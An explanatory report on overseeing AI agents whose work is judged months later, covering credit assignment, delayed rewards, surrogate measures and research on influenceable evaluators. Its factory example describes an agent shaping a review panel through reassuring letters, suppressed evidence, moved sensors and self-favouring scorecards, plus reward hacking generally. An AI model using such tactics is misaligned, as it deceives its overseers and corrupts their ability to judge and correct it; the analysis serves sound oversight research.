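# Supervising AI agents that are judged long after they act and can influence the judge

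## What it means to judge an AI agent months after it acts

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world through tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's ordering system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that an agent reflects on outcomes and adapts to them under human oversight. That oversight requires an evaluator, which is the person, panel or AI model whose verdict on the work becomes a reward, a payment or a decision about the agent. For many tasks the evaluator can reach a verdict at once, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. The quality of other work becomes clear only after months or years, and an agent that stays active in the meantime can affect the verdict as well as the work.

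Suppose an agent manages a factory's maintenance for a fixed term. It decides which machines to inspect, when to replace parts, which repairs can wait and how much to spend, and it files the reports on this work. When the term ends, a panel of engineers and managers rates the whole term. It is an old problem in maintenance that skipped work saves money at once but costs money later, sometimes under another manager. A low repair bill in the early months could therefore result from skilful management or neglect, and the panel has to work out which, partly from records that the agent wrote.

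### Two clocks

The time an agent spends working is different from the delay, which is the time between an action and the verdict on it. The delay depends on how long the action's effects take to show.

The best-known figures for the first clock come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays professionals to do each task, averages the times of those who succeed, fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the figures, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons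 above 16 hours. That November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR updated its plot with tasks estimated to take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

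The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

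METR explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than the length of an agent's run, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task that takes a person 16 hours may therefore take an agent only a few hours.

None of this shortens the time before a decision's results show. The factory's agent might rewrite the lubrication schedule for the whole plant in one afternoon, but a bearing that gets too little grease might turn for a year before it seizes. A faster agent wouldn't change how quickly the bearing wears. It would worsen the mismatch, because it can make many more decisions before anyone can judge the first.

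Agents that run a business face the same problem on a shorter timescale. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) studies such agents in a setting where feedback arrives over weeks and each day's decisions change both the working capital left and the evidence the agent sees afterwards. Early results can also be misleading. In Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building a civilisation, the current score frequently doesn't match the eventual outcome. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) calls such positions "scoreboard traps" and reports that off-the-shelf language models acting as judges have difficulty recognising them too.

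### Reward, foresight and hindsight

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that received a high reward. The reward is a number. A model's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and in the standard formulation, which Qi and colleagues set out, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

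where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Later rewards therefore count for less. If the factory's panel gives one score at the end, every term in the sum is zero except the last, and the score alone does not show which of the agent's many decisions earned it, a problem that researchers call credit assignment.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works best where rewards are easy and quick to measure and hard to fake. According to Newsroom America, it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check a solution, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A poorly chosen reward also encourages reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it.

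When no program can compute the reward, people can supply it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, and RL then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) traces the design to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and its use on large language models to Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. People make these comparisons quickly, during or just after the interaction. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such one-shot judgments can mislead when the consequences come later.

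An evaluator who rates an action before its outcome has to forecast that outcome. Foresight feedback is a rating based on what the evaluator expects an action to lead to, and hindsight feedback is a rating given after the evaluator has seen an outcome, real or simulated. The actual outcome is what happened in the world as a result of the agent's actions, however anyone measured or rated it.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) gives a small example of the difference. In its experiments, AI judges scored 2,849 actions from 167 agent runs, at first seeing only the history up to each action and then more and more of what followed. In one run, an agent put a mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it in a microwave and put it back. When the judge could see only the immediate result of each action, it gave 0.90 to the premature trip to the cabinet and 0.18 to opening the microwave. That second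 score rose to 0.66 once the judge could see the mug being heated, and to 0.76 when it could see the whole run. This is only one run and one judge, but nobody had tried to mislead the judge, and it still gave a useful step a low score because the benefit came later.

An agent can also interfere with the forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's foresight value as the benefit that person expects, given what they believe about the state of the world after talking to an AI system. Because the system helped form that belief, it can raise its rating by raising expectations, without improving what the person eventually gets. For example, a shopper hears rosy advice, rates it highly, buys the product and regrets it. *RLHS* proposes computing the benefit from outcomes that do not depend on what the system told the shopper.

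In the factory, a panel that rates a maintenance plan the day it arrives gives foresight feedback and relies heavily on the agent's description of the plan. A panel that meets after the term can look at the machines, but it has also spent the whole term reading the agent's reports.

### How far ahead training reaches

RL divides experience into episodes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or time-out. Examples include a game of chess and a conversation with a user. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls a natural-seeming unit of this sort the intuitive episode. He distinguishes it from the incentivized episode, the period over which consequences can affect the reward an action receives in training. Training can directly punish a model for ignoring consequences only within that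 period, because no update to the model depends on consequences beyond it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be much shorter.

Calling each day an episode does not guarantee that an agent will learn to ignore later days. Carlsmith describes a toy problem in which an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Krueger and colleagues tested similar setups in 2020 and found that what the agents learned depended on the algorithm. Plain policy-gradient training, which nudges the policy towards actions that brought more reward, taught them to take the point. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that this is because taking always earns 1 point more that day than giving, whatever the agent inherited from the day before, and the update gives no credit for starting the day with inherited points.

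Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, and under some settings it produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time. Days of giving tended to follow other days of giving, so the inherited 10 points raised the estimate for giving. The designers had set the algorithm to ignore future days' reward, but the agents' behavior still responded to an incentive that spanned days.

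Selection among whole agents can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games, after which the designers keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if every ordinary training update was based on a single game. A company that trained its maintenance agents on single days, but kept only those whose full terms had pleased the panel, would be adding this kind of selection, though it would probably affect the agents less than the training updates would.

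A later verdict lengthens the incentivized episode in a more direct way. Suppose an engineer scores the factory agent's work orders every evening and the training update follows overnight. If a skipped inspection wrecks a pump in the spring, the damage doesn't lower the agent's reward, because the update for that day happened long before. Suppose instead that the panel's score for the whole term helps set the reward for every decision in it. The wrecked pump then lowers the reward for the skipped inspection, as intended. But the incentivized episode now runs until the panel votes, and unless somebody shields the panel, the reward for an early action also depends on how that action affected the panel, its records or its scoring rules.

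Carlsmith counts a consequence as part of the incentivized episode only if it has happened by the time of the update and influences the update. Using a forecast of next spring's breakdowns therefore does not extend the episode, although a good enough forecaster could still train an agent to plan for the spring. If the forecasts were perfect, the updates would be the same as those made after waiting until spring.

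A short incentivized episode does not guarantee a short-sighted model either. Training that rewards gold coins collected within ten minutes might produce a model whose goal is to collect coins over all time, because a model with that goal can earn just as much reward within the ten minutes. The length of the incentivized episode determines what training directly pushes for, but a model may also learn goals that extend beyond the episode.

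### What an agent can change before the verdict

An evaluation is influenceable when the agent's actions can affect the standard or the verdict other than through the quality of its work. The factory's agent can affect the panel's rating in three ways without doing better maintenance.

The agent can shape what the evaluators believe or prefer through its monthly letters to the panel. If the letters describe a rising number of vibration alarms as normal for machines of that age, the members may read the alarm log that way when they finally meet. Members who at first cared most about the condition of the machines may also come to care most about cost after months of cheerful letters about savings.

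The agent can shape the evidence. It chooses which machines to inspect, and a machine that nobody inspects has no recorded faults. It can replace a cracked coupling without photographing it, or set the sensor log to overwrite old readings. Each of these choices might be a sensible way to save resources, but each also removes something the panel would have needed. Liang and colleagues cite 2024 theoretical work by Lang and colleagues on a related weakness, which is that RLHF on users' feedback could teach an AI assistant to deceive them when they cannot fully observe what it does.

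The agent can also shape the criteria. Managers might ask it to help draft the panel's scorecard, since it has the most information about the plant. If it proposes counting unplanned stoppages but leaves out measured wear, a neglected plant can score well until the worn parts start to fail, which may be after the term has ended. Even an honest panel with complete records would then be judging by a standard that favours the agent.

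An agent can learn to influence the panel without scheming. If reassuring letters tend to come before high scores, RL makes those letters more likely, whether or not the model has formed any plan about the panel. Some influence is also legitimate. An agent that correctly explains why an alarm is harmless improves the panel's beliefs, so a rule that forbade the agent to affect its evaluators would also forbid useful reports.

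Proposals for supervising such agents differ over when to judge them and what the agent may influence beforehand. One view is that an overseer should approve each step in advance and that the agent's reward should depend only on that approval, so that nothing the agent causes later can add to its reward. Another is that judges should see a simulated future before they rate an action, so that they need not rely on expectations the agent has shaped. Others hold that a simulation cannot replace real outcomes, and that evaluators should wait for those outcomes under conditions that protect both the records and their own judgment. A fourth view is that the agent should be unable to influence the verdict, for instance through escrowed evaluation, which keeps records, criteria and reward outside the agent's reach until a set date of judgment.

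## How a delayed verdict weakens learning

When the factory's panel gives one score for the whole term, the training algorithm has to turn it into a separate adjustment for each of the agent's decisions. A standard method starts with each action's return, which is the discounted sum of later rewards. If the only reward is a score R at step T, the return for an action at step t is γ^(T−t)R. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, such as the average return of comparable runs, to get the action's advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

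Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, assigns credit crudely. The model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every action in that attempt. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, every action in the first and last gets an advantage of +1, and every action in the other two gets −1. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that one wrong tool call on the third turn then brings the same penalty to dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang thinks GRPO works reasonably well when the model writes a single answer, but agents' runs are much longer, averaging about 64 turns in one software-engineering setup.

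### Why one score is noisy

Suppose the outcome of a term is the sum of T independent effects, one for each decision, and each effect has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the outcome is then T. One of the available actions adds 0.5 to the outcome compared with its alternative. To detect this, a developer could run n terms with the action and n with the alternative, and compare the averages. The standard error of the difference is √(2T/n). The true difference equals two standard errors when

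0.5 = 2√(2T/n), which gives n = 32T.

With a single decision (T = 1), the developer needs 32 runs per alternative. This rises to 384 with twelve monthly decisions, or 768 runs across both alternatives, and to 11,680 per alternative with daily decisions for a year. The action is worth 0.5 in every case, but random variation from the other decisions makes its effect harder to detect as their number grows. Even these counts are too low for a reliable test, because an estimate centred on two standard errors falls below that threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of clearing it takes roughly twice as many runs.

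Running many copies of an agent in parallel helps less when their outcomes are correlated. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that if outcomes from the same starting point have a correlation of ρ, any number of parallel runs gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent runs. At a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20.

Discounting reduces the noise by giving less weight to rewards that come long after an action, but it also weakens the signal in those rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. If an inspection saves a pump 1,000 decisions later, the inspection gets almost no credit. Raising γ to 0.999 restores about 37% of the credit, along with much of the noise from the decisions in between. Discounting also usually counts steps rather than days, so with γ = 0.99, an agent that makes 1,000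 decisions in an afternoon gives almost no weight to rewards the next morning.

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with this weakness. Its controller decides when a language-model agent should look up, merge or delete its stored notes. After each task, the last decision gets credit for the full reward, and each earlier one gets a fraction that shrinks geometrically. The controller improved average success on six benchmarks, but the paper acknowledges that a decision to tidy the notes may help later tasks and get no credit for it.

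### The calendar problem

Even a clear verdict is less useful if it comes a year late. The developer could finish the comparison in one term by running 768 factories at once, but using the result to choose a better policy and then testing that policy would take another year. Ten such rounds would take ten years, however many factories took part, whereas a coding agent whose tests finish in a minute can get through ten rounds in a morning.

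By the time a verdict arrives on year-old maintenance decisions, the developer will probably also have replaced the model that made them, given how fast METR's time horizons have grown.

The developer can still train the successor on the old records and the late score. However, the successor may choose actions that the old model rarely tried, and the records would contain little information about those. The successor may also have stopped making the mistakes that the verdict would have corrected.

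### Methods for dividing the credit

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, can get more from a single score by comparing how likely an action was at the time with how likely it is given how the run ended. Suppose an agent opens the microwave in 10% of all the runs that reach a certain point, but in 30% of those that go on to succeed. The ratio is 3, so opening the microwave receives three times the usual credit for a success.

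Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapted this to language models with a method they call HCAPO. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task several times and receives only a final score for each attempt.
2. The algorithm puts the successful end state into the model's prompt and computes how probable the model now finds each action it took.
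3. It divides that probability by the average for all actions in the same run, because the action's ordinary probability over every possible ending is too hard to compute. It also limits how large or small the ratio can become.
4. It multiplies the ratio by the discounted final score and adds a normalised version of the result to GRPO's advantage. In successful runs it sets negative corrections to zero, so that hindsight does not punish steps on the way to a success.

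The extra computation took about 8.3% of training time, since the model only has to score text it has already written. Tan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. HCAPO raised the success rate over GRPO from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Agents trained with it also finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from matching states, scored almost as high, with 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. With three training runs per method and standard deviations of one to three points, HCAPO's lead over GiGPO could easily be chance.

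These are good results for the problem of many actions sharing one score, but they don't address long delays in calendar time, because both environments are simulated, tasks last only about 5 to 20 turns, and the score arrives as soon as the task ends.

HCAPO is one of 69 papers in Zhang's survey, which covers work through the end of July 2026. Zhang sorts the methods by how they compute credit and by what receives it, from single tokens (word fragments) to whole agents in a team.

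| Family | How it assigns credit | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Continue many times from an intermediate point and average the final scores | Being able to return to that point |
| Temporal difference | Train a predictor of the final score and credit an action with the change in the prediction | Enough finished runs to train the predictor |
| Language model as critic | Have a model assess each step, sometimes with the outcome in view | A critic whose assessments match real contributions |
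| Game-theoretic | Compare the result with what would have happened without a step, or with a different one | Results for runs that never took place |
| Information-theoretic | Credit a step with how much it raised the estimated chance of success | A reliable estimate at every step |

The factory fits none of these rows well. Nobody can restore the plant to its condition in March and run the year again. Doing so with everything else held fixed would show an action's effect in far fewer runs than the 32T example requires, because random variation from the other decisions would cancel out. A predictor of the panel's score needs many finished terms to learn from. The remaining option is a language model's opinion about what mattered, which is quick to get but hard to check.

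Zhang warns that knowing how a run ended does not show whether the agent's actions caused the outcome or luck did. Suppose an agent greases half the bearings early and half late, according to some condition that the log omits, and all of them survive. The bearings greased early might have failed if greased late, while the others would have survived either way. Or the bearings greased late might have failed if greased early, while the others would have survived either way. The log would be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the log could determine whether early greasing is better or worse on average, even with more data of the same kind.

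*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), published after the survey's cutoff, compares runs as a partial check. A search agent writes summaries of its work and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The algorithm then looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same question. If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed one does, the turn gets extra credit. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no extra credit. A turn cited at least twice, and only by failed attempts, can get a larger penalty.

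On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, this method beat its strongest competitor by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has only 83 questions, so the smaller gain is about five questions. Yin and colleagues added the comparison partly because a model that assigns its own credit can game the process, for example by citing every turn.

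### Whether outcomes can replace step labels

Another response is to collect more feedback. In process supervision, evaluators label each step as good or bad; in outcome supervision, they label only the result. Early evidence favoured step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on up to 200 solutions per mathematics problem, using each model to pick the best of 500 new solutions. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Those trained only on checks of the final answer did worst, partly because such checks also reward solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

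Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the gap need not be fundamental. In their setting, a learner has recorded runs and the total reward of each, and this total is the sum of unseen rewards for the individual steps. The learner picks the step-reward function whose predicted totals best fit the recorded ones. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any algorithm that requires them. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most a constant times

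H^(3/2) × √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded runs, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a given situation and action and how often the recorded policy did. Learning from outcomes is therefore statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H.

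Those factors can be large. If H grows tenfold, n must grow a thousandfold to keep the bound the same. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a much smaller difference for one class of reasoning chains. Learning from outcome labels takes about 6.7 times as many examples as learning from step labels for 20 steps, and 21.7 times as many for 100. These ratios grow more slowly than the number of steps, so they are consistent with the theorem.

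The coverage assumption is the harder condition to meet. Suppose an agent chooses between two options each month for twelve months, and the records come from a policy that flipped a coin each time. Any particular sequence of twelve choices appears in about one in 4,096 runs, but each option appears in about half the runs in any given month. The theorem was a surprise because it needs only the second kind of coverage. The calendar problem can still make that coverage poor. If the predecessor skipped an inspection in 1% of cases and the successor model skips it in 20% of the same cases, C is at least 20, and the bound requires at least twenty times as many runs as it would with C = 1. If the predecessor never skipped the inspection, the theorem guarantees nothing.

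The assumption is even harder to satisfy for language-model agents. Tan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both define the agent's situation as including its whole history. The final situation and action then amount to the entire sequence, so covering single steps no longer has an advantage over covering whole sequences. The theorem may still help if a short summary of the history, such as the present condition of each machine, contains everything that affects the reward.

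*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) goes outside the theorem's conditions. It extends the positive result to learners that gather their own data, but it also gives a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards. The exponent is the number of dimensions in the reward function, so a short run does not guarantee easy learning.

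Emadi studies processes in which each step blurs the differences made by earlier steps. If at most a fraction η of the statistical difference survives each step, then at most η^k survives k steps, and the number of runs needed to detect it grows as (1/η)^k. Emadi gives the example of a 50-stage semiconductor line with 10,000 test wafers. If η is 0.85, final testing can detect differences made up to about 47 stages earlier, so the line needs at least one intermediate inspection. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 stages, and final testing is enough. Emadi says the theorem's conditions do not hold in this setting because coverage worsens exponentially with the length of the process.

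In a factory, a full overhaul in June leaves neglected and well-kept machines in similar condition, so December's results are weak evidence about January's maintenance. Some of that lost information is harmless, because January's maintenance also has less effect on the machines in December. But the neglect may have made the overhaul necessary, and a score based only on the machines' condition in December leaves out that cost. Inspections along the way would recover some of the information. Emadi finds that spacing them evenly is best when every stage blurs the signal equally, and that their number must grow almost in proportion to the length of the process.

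### Rewards that arrive before the outcome

Developers who cannot wait could give a provisional reward and revise it as information arrives. An engineer might score the agent's spring plan 0.8 in March, then lower the score to 0.6 when vibration rises in July and to 0.3 when a pump seizes in October. The developer trains on the 0.8 at once and later applies corrections of −0.2 and −0.3. Learning can continue in the meantime, and the developer still benefits somewhat from the later evidence.

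It is disputable how far developers would take these revisions. Revised rewards should make a model better at long-range planning, which gives developers a reason to keep revising for as long as possible. A developer in a race might instead prefer training that finishes quickly. The corrections also have the problems of any late verdict, since by October the developer may be correcting a different model. In Carlsmith's terms, every revision that feeds into training extends the incentivized episode to the date of that revision. The initial reward and the corrections add up to the last score (0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3), so an agent can gain by affecting what the engineer believes in October as well as in March.

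A second stopgap replaces the distant outcome with a prediction from early measurements. Economists have long needed something similar, because a job-training programme may affect people's earnings for decades. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method for this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Researchers start with older data that contain both the short-term outcomes S and the long-term outcome Y, and use them to estimate

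index(s) = E[Y | S = s],

the expected long-term outcome for someone with short-term outcomes s. In a new experiment they measure only S, calculate the index for each person, and compare the average index of the people who received the treatment with that of the people who did not.

The difference equals the long-term effect if two conditions hold. The first is the surrogacy assumption that Y is independent of the treatment once S is known, so everything the treatment does to the long-term outcome shows up in the short-term measurements. The second is that the relationship between S and Y is the same in the old data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment in California. Employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than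 those from using the nine-year outcomes directly. Precision can improve because the index leaves out chance events after the early measurements, the same sort of noise that makes the 32T example require so much data.

For the factory, Y could be how long the machines last, and S could be the vibration readings, oil samples and stoppages of the first three months. Suppose that in past records, a fall of 1 millimetre per second in vibration was associated with four more months of machine life. An agent might lower the reading by that amount by balancing a shaft, and so add the four months. It might instead lower the reading just as much by moving the sensor to a stiffer part of the housing, which would add nothing to the machine's life. The index predicts four extra months in both cases. Among machines with the same reading, the agent's choice now predicts how long they will last, so surrogacy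 has failed. The old relationship between vibration and machine life has failed too, because it came from plants where nobody was rewarded for low readings.

This can happen without any tampering, for example if the agent works only on vibration and neglects corrosion, which the index leaves out. A job-training programme stays much the same while economists evaluate it, but RL keeps changing the agent's policy towards whatever raises the index, including actions that don't improve the outcome. Athey and colleagues derive bounds on the bias when surrogacy fails and give ways to test the assumption on additional outcomes. Those tools are more useful for a fixed programme than for an agent that changes with every update, because fully checking each new policy takes as long as the machines last.

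### Credit for influence

All these methods credit actions that raised the verdict, or a prediction of it. Suppose the verdict V is the quality of the work, Q, plus the amount added by the agent's influence on the judge, I. The credit for an action then estimates its effect on Q plus its effect on I. In the example with twelve decisions, a repair that adds 0.5 to Q and a reassuring letter that adds 0.5 to I each take 384 runs per alternative to detect. More runs would make both estimates more precise but would not show which action improved the factory.

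Better methods of credit assignment have the same limitation. If HCAPO's prompt included the news that the panel was pleased, the model might assign the reassuring letter a higher probability and so more credit. Self-Credit would give the letter extra credit if only the successful runs cited it. The regression of Jia and colleagues would correctly assign it a positive step reward, because the letter did raise the total. Approving each step in advance or showing judges the whole trajectory changes what the evaluators know when they decide, but training still gives credit for whatever moved their decision. If letters to the panel do raise its scores, the agent will need less training to learn to write them when credit assignment is more efficient.

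## How an agent can influence a later verdict

An agent usually has to give something up to influence its judge. When the factory's agent writes letters to the panel, it has less time for the machines, and neglected machines lower its rating. An agent that maximises its rating would therefore influence the panel only when this raises the rating more than the neglect lowers it, which depends heavily on how much work a single verdict covers.

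### When shaping the panel pays

Suppose the term lasts T months, and the agent devotes each month either to maintenance or to shaping the panel and its file. A month of maintenance adds one unit of true value. A month of shaping adds none, but it raises the panel's rating of all the agent's work by 10%. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the agent spends m months on shaping, the true value of its work is T − m, and its rating is

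(T − m)(1 + 0.1m).

The table gives the number of shaping months that maximises the rating.

| Term in months (T) | Shaping months (m) | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 12.1 |
| 24 | 7 | 17 | 28.9 |
| 60 | 25 | 35 | 122.5 |

Without shaping, the rating and the true value would both equal T. Over 24 months, shaping therefore lowers the true value from 24 to 17 and raises the rating from 24 to 28.9.

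If the agent can split a month between shaping and maintenance, the rating changes with m at the rate 0.1T − 1 − 0.2m. At m = 0 this rate is positive only when T > 10, so shaping raises the rating only if the term is longer than ten months. The first day of shaping takes one day from maintenance however long the term is, but it improves the rating of all the agent's other work, so the benefit grows with T. (If the agent can only shape for whole months, the term has to exceed 11 months, because 1.1(T − 1) must be greater than T.) Above the ten-month threshold, the rating is highest when m is (T − 10)/2, which is half of the time beyond the first ten months.

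The threshold also depends on how persuasive the agent is. If a month of shaping raises the rating by a fraction k, shaping is worthwhile for the agent once T exceeds 1/k. If k is 25%, the threshold is four months, and one month of shaping in a six-month term would raise the rating from 6 to 6.25. A term short enough for one model may therefore be too long for a more persuasive successor. Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that beyond some capability threshold, agents stop merely exploiting gaps in an evaluation and start to degrade the evaluation itself, but they offer only a partial formal analysis.

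Delay can let the agent influence the panel while giving up even less work. Suppose the agent does twelve months of maintenance and the panel votes six months later, while the agent is still writing to it. The agent can spend those six months shaping the panel's view without doing less maintenance, and this raises its rating from 12 to 19.2. Discounting wouldn't discourage this, because the same score rewards both the maintenance and the shaping on the same date.

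The formula is crude, since no panel would grow 10% more generous every month for ever. A ceiling on the panel's generosity would limit the damage, but the agent would still have an incentive to shape the panel's judgment. If shaping could raise the rating by at most 20%, the best plan for a 24-month term would be two months of shaping, for a rating of 26.4.

### When the evaluator changes

The panel enters the formula as a multiplier. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a more general account, in which the evaluator is part of the world the agent acts on.

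RL usually models a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of possible "cognitive states" of the evaluator. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition rule

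P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the evaluator from θ to θ′. In the factory, s describes the machines and θ describes what the panel believes and cares about. A reassuring letter can change θ and leave every machine as it was.

The paper's main example concerns Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In his original state he would give each exposure −100, and he would not want the system to show him such material even if he later came to like it. Once he has changed, he gives each exposure +100. If the system receives Bob's ratings as they come, and doing nothing earns 0, then steady exposure earns:

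- −100 over one step
- −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps
- −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps
- 800 over ten steps

Influencing Bob produces no net gain or loss after two steps, and a net gain from the third step on. Over a long enough horizon, the best policy is therefore to change Bob, even though he initially objects.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for cases with two cognitive states, where one action moves the person irreversibly from the first to the second. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then it has an incentive to make the change when the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain accumulates over the later steps and eventually exceeds that loss.

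Bob's first rating of −100 does at least discourage a system with a short horizon. A late verdict removes that obstacle. If Bob rates everything at the end, in whatever state he has reached, then one exposure is enough, because the person who judges the exposure is the person it produced. The factory's panel is in a similar position when it votes after reading a whole term of letters. The agent still pays for its influence in lost maintenance, but it never has to face the panel as it was before the letters. (Which version of the evaluator ought to count is a separate and harder question.)

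Carroll and colleagues decide whether a system has influenced someone by comparing what happens with what would have happened under an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. A policy influences the evaluator if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states the evaluator passes through. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the evaluator. The definition is deliberately broad and counts an accurate explanation of a harmless alarm as influence. It also requires a sensible definition of inaction, which is hard to give in a factory where a maintenance agent that did nothing would soon change the panel's opinions too.

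### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

These examples seem to favour judging agents over short periods. A system that plans for one step has no reason to convert Bob if he rates the exposure before it changes him, and a factory agent with a six-month term has no reason to shape the panel. Some kinds of influence also take many steps, so an agent with a short horizon can't discover them in training.

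But Carroll and colleagues found that shortening the horizon can create other incentives. In their example, a recommender system can show a user clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so engagement later falls. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because the later drop falls outside its horizon. With a longer horizon, it chooses better recommendations. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

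The factory's agent could behave in the same way if the panel scored every month separately. An exaggerated report might raise January's score but make the panel suspicious in February, and an agent rewarded only for January would have no reason to protect its credibility. Judging it over a longer period, such as the whole term, would give it that reason and discourage the exaggeration, but would also encourage the patient kind of shaping in the table. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence, so designers have to know which kinds of influence are likely in their setting.

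### When the standard is still open

Sometimes the evaluator hasn't decided what to reward, and the agent can affect the decision. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting to maximise it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child who should be a banker gets a reward of 10 and a child who should be a doctor gets 1.

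A learning process here is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions, given everything the agent has done and observed. Armstrong and colleagues define it as uninfluenceable if there is a rule linking environments to reward functions such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is the agent's complete history, and the sum runs over every possible environment μ. The environment settles which reward function is right, and the agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in. The child is in this position if the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know what they will say. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.

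A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy does not affect the reward function it can expect to learn, averaged over the possible answers, and riggable otherwise. If a child asks one parent which career to pursue, knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable because the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Suppose a child can ask either parent, and each is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". Both answers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't expect to gain by choosing between them. But if the parents would disagree, the child's choice still determines the answer.

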